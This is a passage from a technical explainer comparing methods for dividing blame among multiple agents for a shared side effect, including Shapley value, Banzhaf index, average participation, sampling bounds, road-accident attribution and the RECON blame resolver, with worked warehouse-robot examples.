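A robot that minimized its Shapley value would stay in the corridor and nearly double the harm. With two agents, the Shapley value is the average of two amounts. The first is the harm A could avoid while B carries on as before, which is 2.7 for the corridor and 0 for the packing area. The second is the extra harm A's route would cause if B replanned as well, compared with the best the two could do together. B would then take the other aisle, so the corridor would add no harm and the packing area would still add 3.3. With *n* agents, the others' actual behaviour gets only 1/*n* of the weight, and the rest goes to cases in which some of them replan.

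The Shapley value can therefore be the better incentive if the other agents will replan. If A replans first and minimizes its marginal contribution, it moves to the packing area. Neither robot can then improve anything alone, so the harm stays at 3.3. Under the Shapley value, A stays in the corridor, and B can reduce its share from 4.65 to 0 by taking the other aisle, which would remove all the harm. But if B belongs to another company and never changes its route, A still stays in the corridor and the harm remains at 6.

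### Three other divisions

The Banzhaf index gives every coalition of the other agents equal weight. In the wide-shelf case, A adds 6 to the removable harm when it acts alone or joins only B or only C, and 0 when it joins both, so its index is (6 + 6 + 6 + 0)/4 = 4.5. B adds 6 only when it joins C alone, so its index is 6/4 = 1.5.

Max-efficient rationality assigns as much blame as rationality allows. A computer finds the shares by solving a linear program, which maximizes their sum subject to one limit for each coalition. The idea comes from the core, a concept in game theory that imposes the same limits but also requires efficiency. The core doesn't always exist. In the spare-robot case, for example, the limit for each robot alone is 0, so no shares within the limits can add up to 6.

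Triantafyllou and colleagues devised average participation as a compromise. For each coalition, the method divides *D*(*S*) equally among the members they call pivotal, which are those that are not null players. An agent's blame is the sum of its shares divided by the number of non-empty coalitions, 2ⁿ − 1. In the wide-shelf case, A gets 6 alone, 3 in each pair and 2 in the group of three, so its blame is (6 + 3 + 3 + 2)/7 = 2. B gets nothing alone but the same shares as A in the larger coalitions, so its blame is 8/7, or about 1.14.

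| Method | Pair: A, B | Spare robot: A, B, C | Wide shelf: A, B, C | Wide-shelf total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal contribution | 6, 6 | 0, 0, 0 | 6, 0, 0 | 6 |
| Shapley value | 3, 3 | 2, 2, 2 | 4, 1, 1 | 6 |
| Banzhaf index | 3, 3 | 3, 3, 3 | 4.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 7.5 |
| Average participation | 3, 3 | 1.14 each | 2, 1.14, 1.14 | 4.29 |
| Max-efficient rationality | any split of 6 | 0, 0, 0 | 6, 0, 0 | 6 |

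The Banzhaf index assigns more than the whole harm in both cases with three robots. Max-efficient rationality has no unique answer in the pair case. It allows 6 for A and 0 for B, which breaks symmetry, so the operator needs a rule for choosing among the solutions. All five methods give null players nothing. They meet the other conditions as follows:

| Condition | Marginal contribution | Shapley | Banzhaf | Average participation | Max-efficient rationality |
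|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Efficiency | no | yes | no | weaker form | no |
| Rationality | no | no | no | no | yes |
| Symmetry | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Young's monotonicity | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Performance monotonicity | yes | no | no | weaker form | no |

The weaker form of efficiency requires the total blame to equal the average of *D*(*S*) over all non-empty coalitions. The weaker form of performance monotonicity compares only policies under which the same agents are pivotal. Average participation meets this monotonicity condition because each *D*(*S*) that agent *i* shares in is the best reachable *J* minus the actual *J*, and *i*'s own policy affects only the actual *J*. In the example with the shut aisle, A's average participation correctly falls from 1.9 in the corridor to 0.55 in the packing area.

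Without the restriction to the same pivotal agents, an agent's blame can rise even though the harm falls. In the three-route game behind the impossibility proof, B stops being pivotal when A moves to the packing area. If the harm there were 5 instead of 3.3, A's average participation would rise from 3 to 3.33 with that move, although the harm would fall. The looser condition is an advantage in the spare-robot case. If A leaves the corridor, its blame falls from 1.14 to 0 even though the harm stays at 6, so A has some reason to start clearing the corridor, which it doesn't have under marginal contribution.

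The incentive from average participation is also weak. When all *n* agents are pivotal, an agent that improves the group's score by 6 lowers its own blame by 6/*n*. This doesn't matter if the agent minimizes only its blame, since the best policy still has the least blame. But a warehouse robot weighs its blame against its own deliveries. In a fleet of ten, a robot would refuse a detour that lowered its delivery score by 1, even if the detour removed a harm of 6, because its blame would fall by only 0.6. Multiplying every share by ten would correct the incentive, but the shares could then add up to several times the harm.

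Average participation also depends on how many idle robots the monitor lists. If the monitor adds one idle robot at the loading dock to the pair case, the average participation of A and B drops from 3 each to about 2.57, because the number of non-empty coalitions rises from three to seven. Their Shapley values stay at 3.

### Two experiments

Triantafyllou and colleagues tested performance monotonicity in a grid of 64 cells, some with a severe penalty, where two agents steer the same vehicle to a goal. The first agent chooses moves partly using incorrect penalty values. The second can override a move with the best one, at a penalty of 0.05. It plans its overrides using a model of how often the first agent follows the best policy, and the experimenters varied the model's accuracy.

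When the second agent has the correct model, its policy is the best reply to the first agent's, so a method that gives good incentives should assign the second agent the least blame in that case. Marginal contribution and average participation did this. The Shapley value and the Banzhaf index, which are identical for two agents, assigned it less blame when its model was wrong than when it was correct.

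This happens because, in the two-agent formula, half of the second agent's Shapley value depends on how its policy would do if the first agent also replanned. The first agent would then make no mistakes, so every override would waste 0.05. The Shapley value therefore gives the second agent an incentive to override less often than the first agent's actual mistakes require. Training a supervising agent on Shapley shares could produce one that intervenes too rarely.

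The other experiment tested harm that several agents must act together to remove. Four agents move along a graph with an upper and a lower level. At each step the group earns 1 if at least *m* agents choose the lower level and loses 1 otherwise. All four always choose the upper level, so the group loses 1 each time.

If any *m* of the four agents are enough to cause the side effect, we can find the total blame by counting coalitions. An agent makes a difference by joining a coalition only if it has exactly *m* − 1 other members. Of the eight coalitions that the other three agents can form, 1, 3, 3 and 1 have that size for *m* = 1, 2, 3 and 4. Multiplying each count by the four agents and dividing by the eight coalitions gives the Banzhaf totals. For average participation, the total is the fraction of the 15 non-empty coalitions that have at least *m* members.

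The actual experiment was slightly different. The agents had weights of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and those that changed needed a combined weight of 1, 7, 9 or 10. At the second level, for instance, two agents were enough only if they were the two heaviest. The table gives the total blame as a fraction of the shortfall, with the weighted result in brackets where it differs from the simple count.

| *m* | Marginal contribution | Max-efficient rationality | Shapley | Banzhaf | Average participation |
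|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3/2 (5/4) | 11/15 (1/3) |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3/2 (3/4) | 1/3 (2/15) |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/15 |

The weighted figures agree with the published results. Triantafyllou and colleagues report that marginal contribution assigns too much at *m* = 1 and nothing at *m* = 2, and that average participation assigns much less as *m* grows. They name only *m* = 2 as a level where the Banzhaf index assigns too much, but under a simple count the index would also assign too much at *m* = 3.

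The last row shows a serious weakness of average participation as a description. Suppose ten robots each carry a shelf wide enough to block the corridor alone. The corridor opens only if all ten leave, so only one of the 1,023 non-empty coalitions can remove the harm. The ten robots' blame therefore totals 6/1,023, even though any one of them would have caused the entire harm by itself. The Shapley value assigns each robot 0.6.

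### Uncertain policies

These calculations require the agents' policies, but a monitor may have to estimate them from records alone. The simplest approach is to choose the most plausible policies and treat them as correct. In both test environments, this typically gave an agent more blame than it would have received with its true policy, and the excess grew with the uncertainty.

Triantafyllou and colleagues consider two safeguards for a monitor that knows only a set of plausible joint policies, which includes the true one. The first calculates the Shapley values for the plausible policy that performs best. The shortfall is then no larger than the true one, so the total blame is never too high, although a single agent's blame still can be. The second calculates each agent's blame separately, using the plausible policy that gives that agent the least, so no agent is blamed more than it would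 be under the true policy. They call this condition Blackstone consistency, after the English jurist William Blackstone, who wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer.

For example, suppose the monitor knows that A and B blocked the corridor but can't tell whether C was in it too. If C was there, this is the spare-robot case and each robot's share is 2. If it wasn't, A and B get 3 each and C gets 0. The harm is 6 either way, so the first safeguard permits both answers and may give C a share of 2 even if it wasn't there. To protect each robot, a Blackstone-consistent monitor gives A and B their minimum of 2 and C its minimum of 0. These shares add up to 4, leaving 2 units of harm unassigned, because no single account of the incident gives all three robots their minimum.

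Marginal contribution does worse here. It gives A and B 6 each if C was elsewhere and 0 if C was present, so the Blackstone-consistent version gives everyone 0. The experiments had a similar result. As the possible error in the estimated policies grew, the consistent versions of marginal contribution and max-efficient rationality were the first to assign no blame. Average participation stayed closest to the shares it would have given with the true policies, while the Shapley value assigned more in total. This is weaker evidence for average participation than it seems, because smaller shares leave less room for error, and a scheme that always assigned 0 would have no error at all.

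The exact minimum is also hard to compute, so the experiments used a lower bound, which reduces the blame further. In the graph environment, computing Shapley values took about 2 seconds on a laptop with known policies and about 92 seconds in the Blackstone-consistent version. Triantafyllou and colleagues add that too little blame is also a problem, because agents with reduced penalties have less reason to improve. A monitor that protects robots from unjust blame will therefore also fail to penalize some careless ones.

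### When the agents don't know each other's choices

So far, the monitor has been the one lacking information. *An Axiomatic Approach to Formalized Responsibility Ascription* (Hiller, Israel and Heitzig, 2021) finds a related conflict when the agents themselves lack information. It gives each decision a value between 0 and 1, according to how much the decision raised the probability of a bad outcome, and these values need not add up to any particular total.

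Their example has two self-driving vehicles that approach each other on a road with two lanes. They avoid a crash if both move to their own right or both to their own left. The second vehicle chooses without knowing what the first has done. Three conditions seem reasonable:

- **Knowledge symmetry:** the same action gets the same value in situations that the agent can't tell apart.
- **Avoidance:** if one action is certain to prevent the harm and every other action is certain to cause it, the agent gets 0 for the safe action.
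- **Full contribution:** if one action is certain to cause the harm and every other action is certain to prevent it, the agent gets 1 for the harmful action.

If the first vehicle has moved to its right, the second gets 0 for moving right and 1 for moving left. These values are reversed if the first has moved to its left. But the second vehicle can't tell which way the first moved, so moving right must have the same value in both cases. It can't be both 0 and 1, so the three conditions can't all hold, although any two of them can.

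Hiller and colleagues would keep knowledge symmetry because responsibility should not depend on facts an agent doesn't know. An operator then has to choose between two undesirable results. With full contribution, both directions get a value of 1, and the second vehicle cannot avoid responsibility. Hiller and colleagues prove a similar conflict for outcomes: given knowledge symmetry, no measure can both guarantee every group a strategy free of responsibility and ensure that somebody is responsible for every avoidable harm that didn't involve chance. The second demand is much weaker than efficiency, since any positive amount for any group would satisfy it. Relaxing efficiency therefore doesn't remove the conflict when agents have to choose without knowing what the others will do.

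A separate measure has been proposed for each side. The risk measure compares an action with the best alternative in the circumstances that make the action look worst. The negligence measure subtracts from this the smallest risk that the agent could have taken. Suppose a car approaches a deer and would succeed in swerving around it 30% of the time. If the car drives straight on, it crashes only if the deer stays put, which has an unknown probability. Swerving looks worst if the deer would have moved, because it raises the probability of a crash from 0 to 0.7. Driving on looks worst if the deer stays, because the probability then rises from 0.7 to 1. Swerving therefore has a risk of 0.7 and a negligence of 0.4, while driving on has a risk of 0.3 and a negligence of 0.

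For the two vehicles, the risk measure assigns the second vehicle a score of 1 for either direction, and the negligence measure assigns it 0. A traffic rule such as "keep right" would settle the matter in practice, but both measures are based only on the choices and consequences in the model, not on duties.

Hiller and colleagues combine several decisions by multiplying the parts of responsibility that remain unassigned and subtracting the product from 1. If a machine's operator ignores a warning twice, with a value of 0.9 each time, the total is 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.99. Repairing the machine afterwards doesn't lower this total.

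### The case for each side

The best argument for full division is that the other conditions are too easy to satisfy. Triantafyllou and colleagues point out that a scheme which always gives everyone 0 meets all of the standard conditions except efficiency. In the spare-robot case, marginal contribution and max-efficient rationality both give everyone 0, so someone who saw only those figures could not tell a blocked corridor from an empty one. If the shares add up to 6, the reader can at least see how much harm there was and check that none of it was left out.

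Performance monotonicity matters more when the shares are part of the robots' objectives than when they only appear in an incident report. A robot with such an objective can choose the more harmful route because that route gives it a lower share, as in the example with the shut aisle. The same shares would mislead a reader of the report less, because the reader also sees the harm itself.

Incentives to improve a score can encourage bad conduct if the score leaves out important rules. Triantafyllou and colleagues describe two drivers who collide at a junction, both below the speed limit. One ignored a stop sign but could not have prevented the crash by acting differently. The other broke no rule but would probably have avoided the crash by speeding. If blame depends only on outcomes, the second driver deserves more of it, and a performance-monotone scheme would encourage that driver to speed.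 Triantafyllou and colleagues regard rules of conduct as a complement to their methods. A warehouse operator who wants robots to keep to a speed limit would have to add the limit to the plans or to the score, because no division of the penalty will enforce it.

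## The cost of computing Shapley blame

Computing exact Shapley values requires computing the harm of every coalition. Three robots form only eight coalitions, so the calculations so far fit into small tables. In general, *n* robots form 2ⁿ coalitions, which is 33,554,432 for a fleet of 25 and about 1.3 × 10³⁰ for a fleet of 100. Difference rewards with one default per robot require only *n* + 1 evaluations of the penalty. If each evaluation takes a second, a monitor can compute the difference rewards for a fleet of 25 in 26 seconds, while the exact Shapley values take 388 days.

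The Banzhaf index, average participation and max-efficient rationality have the same problem, because they also use the removable harm of every coalition. Difference rewards take little computation even when the default is an average over a robot's possible actions. With five actions per robot, the monitor needs at most 4*n* + 1 evaluations, or 101 for the fleet of 25.

### What one evaluation involves

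In the corridor cases, one evaluation means counting the robots still in the corridor. That takes almost no time if the monitor has a formula for the penalty and the defaults are fixed. If one robot's absence would change where the others go, the monitor has to rerun a simulation. If the simulation includes random events, it may need many runs for a single coalition.

The work grows again when the default is the best that the agents could have done, because the monitor first has to find out what that is. Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Who is Responsible?*, do this for road accidents. They divide the road into cells and compute a table *Q*(*s*, *a*, *t*), the lowest probability of an accident within the next *t* steps if the vehicles are in joint state *s* and take joint action *a* now. With no steps left, *Q* is 1 if the accident has already happened and 0 otherwise. For longer periods,

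*Q*(*s*, *a*, *t*) = Σ over all *s′* of *p*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) × min over *a′* of *Q*(*s′*, *a′*, *t* − 1).

Planning for the whole group on a road with 8 cells, where each of n vehicles has up to four actions, requires a table with up to 32ⁿ entries per step. For three vehicles that is 32,768 entries, and for ten it is about 10¹⁵. Ten vehicles form only 1,024 coalitions, so computing a single plan is a bigger obstacle here than the number of coalitions.

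This method needs only one table for all the coalitions because it assumes that every vehicle drives safely from the next step on. Under Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic's definition of *D*(*S*), the agents outside *S* keep their actual policies throughout, so each coalition is a separate planning problem, and ten robots can require 1,023 plans. In Baier and colleagues' transition systems, computing the shares is #P-complete under the pessimistic assumption, even though a program can check one coalition in polynomial time.

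### Sampling the orders

Since the Shapley value is an average over orders, a monitor can estimate it by drawing *m* orders at random and averaging what each robot adds in them.

Maleki, Tran-Thanh and colleagues (2013), in *Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation*, work out how many orders are enough. An earlier bound relied on the central limit theorem, which is exact only as the sample becomes infinitely large. They use Hoeffding's inequality instead, which holds for any sample size. If a robot's additions lie within a range *r*, the probability that its estimate is off by ε or more is at most

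2 exp(−2*m*ε² / *r*²).

To keep this below δ, the monitor needs at least *r*² ln(2/δ) / (2ε²) orders. For an error of at most 5% of the range, *r*² / (2ε²) is 200. For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(2/δ) is 3.69, so the monitor needs 738 orders for a single robot.

The same orders work for all the robots, but each of the 25 estimates could miss by more than the allowed error. Dividing the permitted 5% chance of this equally among them gives each a δ of 0.002. The bound is then 200 × ln(1,000), or 1,382 orders. Each order takes 25 evaluations, one after each robot's switch, for a total of 34,550. This is about a thousandth of the number needed for the exact values, and at one evaluation per second it takes under ten hours.

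| Robots | Difference rewards | Sampled Shapley values | Exact Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 2,874 | 8 |
| 10 | 11 | 11,990 | 1,024 |
| 25 | 26 | 34,550 | 33,554,432 |
| 100 | 101 | 165,900 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

At this accuracy, sampling takes less computation than exact calculation when there are 15 or more robots. Adding robots requires few extra orders, because the number of orders grows only with the logarithm of *n*. Halving the error takes four times as many orders, because in Maleki and colleagues' formula the error is proportional to *r*/√*m*, although they describe it as proportional to *r*/*m*.

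An error of 5% of the largest possible addition can be more than a robot's whole share. Suppose the wide-shelf case had 10 wide-shelf robots and 15 ordinary ones in the corridor. As before, a wide-shelf robot blocks the corridor together with any other robot, and ordinary robots can pass each other. An ordinary robot completes the blockage only if it comes second, after a wide-shelf robot, which happens in 10/25 × 15/24 = 1/4 of the orders. A wide-shelf robot completes it in the other 3/4. The harm is 6, so the ordinary robots get 1.5 in total, or 0.1 each, and the wide-shelf robots get 4.5, or 0.45 each. An error of 5% of 6 is 0.3, which is three times an ordinary robot's share.

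The range here is 6, so 1,382 orders guarantee each share only to within 0.3. To guarantee that every wide-shelf robot ranks above every ordinary one, each estimate has to be within 0.175 of the true share, which takes 4,061 orders and about 100,000 evaluations. Hoeffding's bound allows for the worst case, though. In this fleet, the standard error after 1,382 orders is about 0.04 for a wide-shelf robot and 0.02 for an ordinary one, so the ranking will usually be right.

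Sampled shares still add up to exactly 6, because the harm the robots add in each order totals 6. A null player still gets exactly 0. Symmetry holds only approximately, because two identical robots can get different shares from the sampled orders, but the monitor can correct this by giving each of them the average of their shares. Rare contributions are harder to correct for. A robot that adds harm in only one order in 10,000 will probably get 0 from a sample of 1,382 orders, just as a null player would.

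Maleki and colleagues suggest reducing the error by grouping the coalitions by size and sampling each group separately. This helps most when an agent adds similar amounts to the coalitions in a group. If any two of 25 robots would block the corridor, a robot adds 6 to a coalition of one other robot and 0 to a coalition of any other size, so one sample from each group gives its exact share of 0.24.

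*Approximating the Shapley Value without Marginal Contributions* (2023) separately estimates the average harm of coalitions with a robot and of coalitions without it, then subtracts the second from the first. A single evaluation can then improve the estimates for many robots. The error bound grows with the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*n*, which is 3.8 for 25 robots and 5.2 for 100. The bound also depends on how much the harm varies between coalitions, so the saving differs from case to case. If any two robots would block the corridor, then with 25 robots the method needs about nine tenths as many evaluations as the comparable bound for sampled orders. With 100 robots, it needs about a third as many.

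### Robots of the same type

Sampling is unnecessary if many robots are interchangeable. In the fleet of 10 wide-shelf and 15 ordinary robots, the harm depends only on how many of each type are in the coalition. A coalition can have 0 to 10 wide-shelf robots and 0 to 15 ordinary ones, so the harm has to be computed for only 11 × 16 = 176 combinations instead of 33,554,432 coalitions.

The monitor evaluates each of these once and then counts how often it occurs. Let *v*(*j*, *k*) be the harm of *j* wide-shelf and *k* ordinary robots. The other robots include 9 with wide shelves and 15 without, so a wide-shelf robot's share is

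Σ over *j* from 0 to 9 and *k* from 0 to 15 of C(9, *j*) × C(15, *k*) × [ (*j* + *k*)! (24 − *j* − *k*)! / 25! ] × [ *v*(*j* + 1, *k*) − *v*(*j*, *k*) ].

C(9, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* robots from 9, and the factor with factorials is the usual Shapley weight. The result is exact, and here it is 0.45 for each wide-shelf robot.

Robots with identical hardware aren't always interchangeable. If five of the wide-shelf robots were in a second corridor, they would be a separate type, and the number of distinct coalitions would rise to 6 × 6 × 16 = 576. If every robot had a different load or route, each would be its own type, and there would again be 2ⁿ distinct coalitions.

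Some penalties need no coalitions at all. Suppose the joint penalty is a sum of terms *b* log(*aN* + 1), where each term depends only on the number *N* of robots of one kind. The constant *b* sets the size of the penalty and *a* sets how soon it levels off, as the penalties in Rustagi and Saisubramanian's simulations do. Suppose also that a robot adds no penalty once it is removed. By additivity, the monitor can divide each term separately. Robots of other kinds are null players in that term, and the *N* robots of the right kind are interchangeable, so each gets

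*b* log(*aN* + 1) / *N*.

With *a* = *b* = 1 and ten robots, the term is ln(11) = 2.398 and each robot's share is 0.240. A robot's marginal contribution is ln(11) − ln(10) = 0.095, so the ten marginal contributions add up to 0.953, only 40% of the harm. But a share of 0.240 is too strong an incentive. A robot that minimized its share plus its own delays would accept a delay of 0.2 to leave the group, although leaving would reduce the harm by only 0.095.

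The formula fails if the kinds affect each other. It can't represent a corridor that one wide shelf and one ordinary shelf block together, although counting by type still works in that case. It also fails if a wide-shelf robot's default is to carry an ordinary shelf through the same corridor, because removing the robot from one term then adds it to another.

### Responsibility for road accidents

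Niu and colleagues use their table of accident probabilities to divide responsibility for recorded collisions. For every step of the recording and every coalition of vehicles, they calculate how likely the collision would have been under these assumptions:

1. All vehicles start from their recorded positions at that step.
2. The members of the coalition take the safest joint action, while the others repeat their recorded actions.
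3. From the next step on, every vehicle drives as safely as possible.

The method adds the probabilities over all steps, uses the Shapley value to divide the changes among the vehicles, and scales the shares so that they sum to 1. Each vehicle's scaled share is its degree of responsibility.

They tested this on three types of crash from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which they recreated in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Each test used the ten seconds before the collision.

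| Collision | Cells | Degree of responsibility | Memory | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A car hits a standing pedestrian while a second car drives beside it | 12 | first car 1, second car 0 | 6.7 MB | 3.0 s |
| A car making a U-turn collides with a motorcycle, with an SUV nearby | 8 | car 0.5, motorcycle 0.5, SUV 0 | 115.3 MB | 88.5 s |
| An SUV leaving a gas station merges into a truck | 9 | SUV 1, truck 0 | 5.4 MB | 1.6 s |

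The second collision took about 30 times as long to analyze as the first, mainly because it involved one more vehicle. It has the same structure as the pair case, since either the car or the motorcycle could have prevented it by stopping. Many people would still put more blame on the driver who made the U-turn. Niu and colleagues acknowledge that their measure leaves out laws and driving conventions.

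The third result assumes that the truck had no alternative to cruising in its lane, which makes it a null player, as A was when its wide shelf fitted no other aisle. If the truck could have braked in time, either vehicle could have prevented the collision, and each would get 0.5.

Under the third assumption in the list, agents also bear no responsibility for mistakes that somebody could still have corrected. Vehicles in these tests always reach the cell they aim for, so only the step that made the collision unavoidable affects the shares. For example, starting the U-turn carries no responsibility if both vehicles could still have stopped afterwards. Because the shares always sum to 1, they don't show how avoidable the accident was. A vehicle that could have reduced the risk from 100% to 99%, when nobody else could have reduced it at all, gets a degree of 1.

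The printed formula also gives coalitions slightly different weights from the Shapley value, possibly because of a misprint. This doesn't change the blame for the three collisions, but in the wide-shelf case the printed weights would give 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 instead of the correct values of about 0.67, 0.17 and 0.17.

For larger groups, Niu and colleagues propose two shortcuts. The first tests each vehicle separately and keeps only those that could have lowered the risk by some minimum amount by changing only their own action. If 5 of 25 vehicles pass, 32 coalitions remain. The number of tests grows in proportion to the number of vehicles.

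However, this pruning fails in the cases where the Shapley value is most useful. In the spare-robot case, no robot can open the corridor alone, so the test would discard all three and leave nobody to blame. In the wide-shelf case, it would keep only A, whose share would rise from 4 to 6, the same as its marginal contribution. Testing pairs as well would fix both cases, but it would still miss cases where the corridor opens only if three robots all leave.

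The other shortcut lets the monitor ignore distant vehicles, which usually have little influence on a collision. It represents the vehicles as points in a network, with links between those that affect each other directly. Suppose that changing the states and actions of all vehicles more than *k* links away changes *Q* by at most *c*γᵏ⁺¹, where γ is between 0 and 1. The error in a share from ignoring those vehicles then shrinks at the same exponential rate as *k* grows. With γ = 0.5, each further link halves the bound.

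The condition is plausible on an open road but less so in a warehouse with a single exit, where a stopped robot can hold up others far behind it. Niu and colleagues leave chains of collisions to future work. Their tests had at most three vehicles, too few to show how either shortcut performs in a large group.

### Single actions as players

A monitor may also want to know when the trouble started. Tang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems*, divide the blame among single actions, so that each agent counts as a separate player at every time step. They studied simulations of an economy, a stock market and a social network, with language models as the agents. An extreme event occurs when a measure of risk passes a threshold set by experts. In the economy and the market, the measure tracks how unpredictable inflation or share prices have become.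 In the social network, it is the variance of the users' opinions.

An average run of the simulated economy has 10 agents and 33.8 steps, or 338 actions, which can form more than 10¹⁰¹ coalitions. Tang and colleagues therefore sampled 1,000 orders of the actions per run, which takes about 338,000 reruns. In each rerun, the actions in the coalition stay as recorded, and a safe action replaces each action outside it. A trader's safe action is to hold its shares, and a social network user's is to do nothing.

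These reruns don't call the language models again, which saves a great deal of computation but also means that the agents can't react to the changes. If one trader bought shares because another trader's order had raised the price, it still buys them in a rerun without that order.

To check the sampling, Tang and colleagues ran smaller simulations of the economy and the market, with 4 agents and 5 steps, so that they could calculate the scores exactly from all 1,048,576 coalitions. They compared the estimated and exact scores by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers are proportional. The similarity ranged from 0.66 to 0.98 with 10 sampled orders, depending on the model and the simulation, and was at least 0.99 in every case with 1,000.

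The similarity is good evidence for the large scores, which dominate it, but weaker evidence for the ranking of small scores. It also comes from 20 actions, not 338. For 338 actions, Hoeffding's bound guarantees the scores only to within about 7% of the range, while the average action accounts for 0.3% of the risk.

The main test replaced the highest-scoring actions with safe ones and measured how much the final risk fell. Tang and colleagues compared Shapley scores with random scores, two methods that ask a language model to judge the actions, and AgenTracer, which also uses counterfactuals. These are the results for GPT-4o mini:

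| Simulation | Actions replaced | Risk reduction with Shapley scores | With the best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | 3 | 36.3% | 5.3% |
| Economy | 10 | 45.4% | 27.5% |
| Stock market | 3 | 38.2% | 16.6% |
| Stock market | 10 | 60.1% | 21.8% |
| Social network | 3 | 17.9% | 22.2% |
| Social network | 10 | 39.7% | 39.3% |

Across five models, the Shapley scores did best in 24 of 30 comparisons. One of these results is doubtful, because the stock-market figures for replacing three actions are identical for GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, including those for the random baseline, which could have differed by chance. The test also favours the Shapley scores somewhat, since it uses the same simulator and safe actions that produced them. Each result rests on only five runs.

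Acting on even the best scores sometimes made things worse. With Qwen-Plus in the economy, replacing the three highest-scoring actions raised the risk by 32%. A Shapley value averages an action's effect over all coalitions, so it doesn't predict what happens when only a few actions change.

Tang and colleagues add up the scores of each agent's actions and conclude that a small subset of agents usually drives an extreme event. Their evidence is a Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, that is often above 0.4. But a group of ten has a coefficient of 0.4 when six members share the risk equally and four contribute nothing. Many of their results are therefore compatible with most of the agents being involved.

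Treating each action as a player and adding up each agent's shares also gives different results from treating the agents as players. Suppose that the blockage in the pair case requires two actions by A, entering the corridor and then slowing down, and one by B. All three actions are necessary, so each gets 2, which gives A a total of 4 and B a total of 2. With the robots as players, each robot gets 3. An operator who wants to compare robots should therefore use robots as the players, which also leaves far fewer coalitions to evaluate.

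### Claims of speed, and missing information

Some papers report savings that their tests don't support. *MACIE* (Weinberg, 2025) combines Shapley values with a learned causal model and reports an average run time of 0.79 seconds per data set. The tool samples coalitions to avoid evaluating them all, but it drew 12 to 15 samples in tests with only two or three agents, which form 4 or 8 coalitions. The run times given for rival methods are estimates from other publications. The paper also contradicts itself about the traffic simulation, where the results list negative contributions for all three agents and the discussion says they were all positive. These tests therefore provide no evidence that the tool would be fast or accurate for a fleet.

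Replacing the Shapley value with a measure based on actual causes doesn't remove the need for approximation either. Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023), in *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs*, look for sets of actions whose change would have prevented the outcome and from which no action can be left out. If each robot makes one decision without seeing the others, its degree of responsibility is 1 divided by the size of the smallest such set that includes it. Each robot gets 1 in the pair case and 1/2 in the spare-robot case. With the wide shelf, A gets 1 and B and C get 1/2 each. These degrees needn't add up to a fixed total.

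Finding the sets exactly is intractable in general, so Triantafyllou and Radanovic use Monte Carlo tree search, which tries promising combinations first and stops after a fixed amount of computation. In three card games played in teams, it almost always came closer to the exact degrees than random or exhaustive search did.

They also tested what happens when the monitor doesn't know which random events occurred. The method then draws possible events that fit the record, calculates the degrees for each draw and averages them. If the record contains too little information about those events, the average can be far from the true degrees even with unlimited computing. The same limit applies to Shapley values that a monitor calculates from reruns. Sampling more orders reduces the sampling error, but not the error from replaying the wrong random events.

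## RECON, a method that divides a side-effect penalty

RECON, which Rustagi and Saisubramanian presented at the robotics conference ICRA in 2025, changes only one robot at a time, as the marginal contribution does, and so avoids the computation that coalitions require. It then rescales the results so that they add up to the joint penalty. However, robots that had no part in the harm also get some of the blame.

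### From separate plans to new plans

The method has four steps:

1. Each robot computes the best policy for its own task, without any information about side effects. Rustagi and Saisubramanian call the result the naive policy.
2. A central monitor computes the joint penalty for the robots' combined behaviour.
3. If the penalty exceeds the operator's tolerance, a program called the blame resolver divides the penalty of each joint state among the robots.
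4. The robots compute new policies. Each robot's task is its first objective, and keeping its own blame low is its second.

Only the monitor and the blame resolver need the penalty function. The robots never plan jointly, so a fleet of 100 requires 100 separate plans and then up to 100 new ones. Planning separately works under the assumption that no robot's movements depend on another's.

### Counterfactual neighbours

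The blame resolver compares the actual joint state with a set of similar joint states, called counterfactual neighbours. A neighbour for robot A differs from the actual state only in the features of A that affect the side effect. If A is carrying a wide shelf in the corridor, one neighbour has A carrying a small shelf there and another has A there without a shelf. The blame resolver uses only valid neighbours, which are those the system can reach.

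Most of a robot's state doesn't affect the harm. In the warehouse simulation, each robot has up to 4,050 states, because it can be in any of 225 grid cells, carry a big shelf, a small one or none, have the shelf at any of three stages of processing, and have finished the task or not. Moving A one cell further along the same corridor doesn't change the penalty, so comparing those two states wouldn't help measure A's part in it. If the blame resolver varies only the shelf's size, its stage and whether the robot is in a corridor, there are at most 18 combinations. Each robot then has at most 17 neighbours, and a fleet of 25 needs at most 426 evaluations of the penalty per joint state, compared with 33,554,432 for exact Shapley values.

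Let *R* be the penalty in the actual joint state, *R*\* the largest penalty possible in any joint state, and *m*ᵢ the lowest penalty among robot *i*'s valid neighbours. The blame resolver first computes a score for each robot,

*b*ᵢ = ½ [ *R*\* + ε + (*R* − *m*ᵢ) ],

and then divides the penalty in proportion to the scores:

*B*ᵢ = *R* × *b*ᵢ / (the sum of all robots' scores).

The term *R* − *m*ᵢ is the robot's marginal contribution, with its best alternative as the default. It can be negative if every neighbour is worse than what happened, so adding *R*\* keeps the score positive. The constant ε, which was 0.0001 in the experiments, prevents division by zero, and we can ignore it here.

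In the wide-shelf case, *R* and *R*\* are both 6:

| Wide-shelf case | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest penalty the robot could reach alone, *m*ᵢ | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Marginal contribution, *R* − *m*ᵢ | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Score, *b*ᵢ | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Blame, *B*ᵢ | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The Shapley values are 4, 1 and 1, so both methods put A first.

### What the added constant does

Without ε, the two formulas combine into one. For *n* robots with marginal contributions *D*ᵢ,

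*B*ᵢ = *R* × (*R*\* + *D*ᵢ) / (*nR*\* + the sum of all *D*ⱼ).

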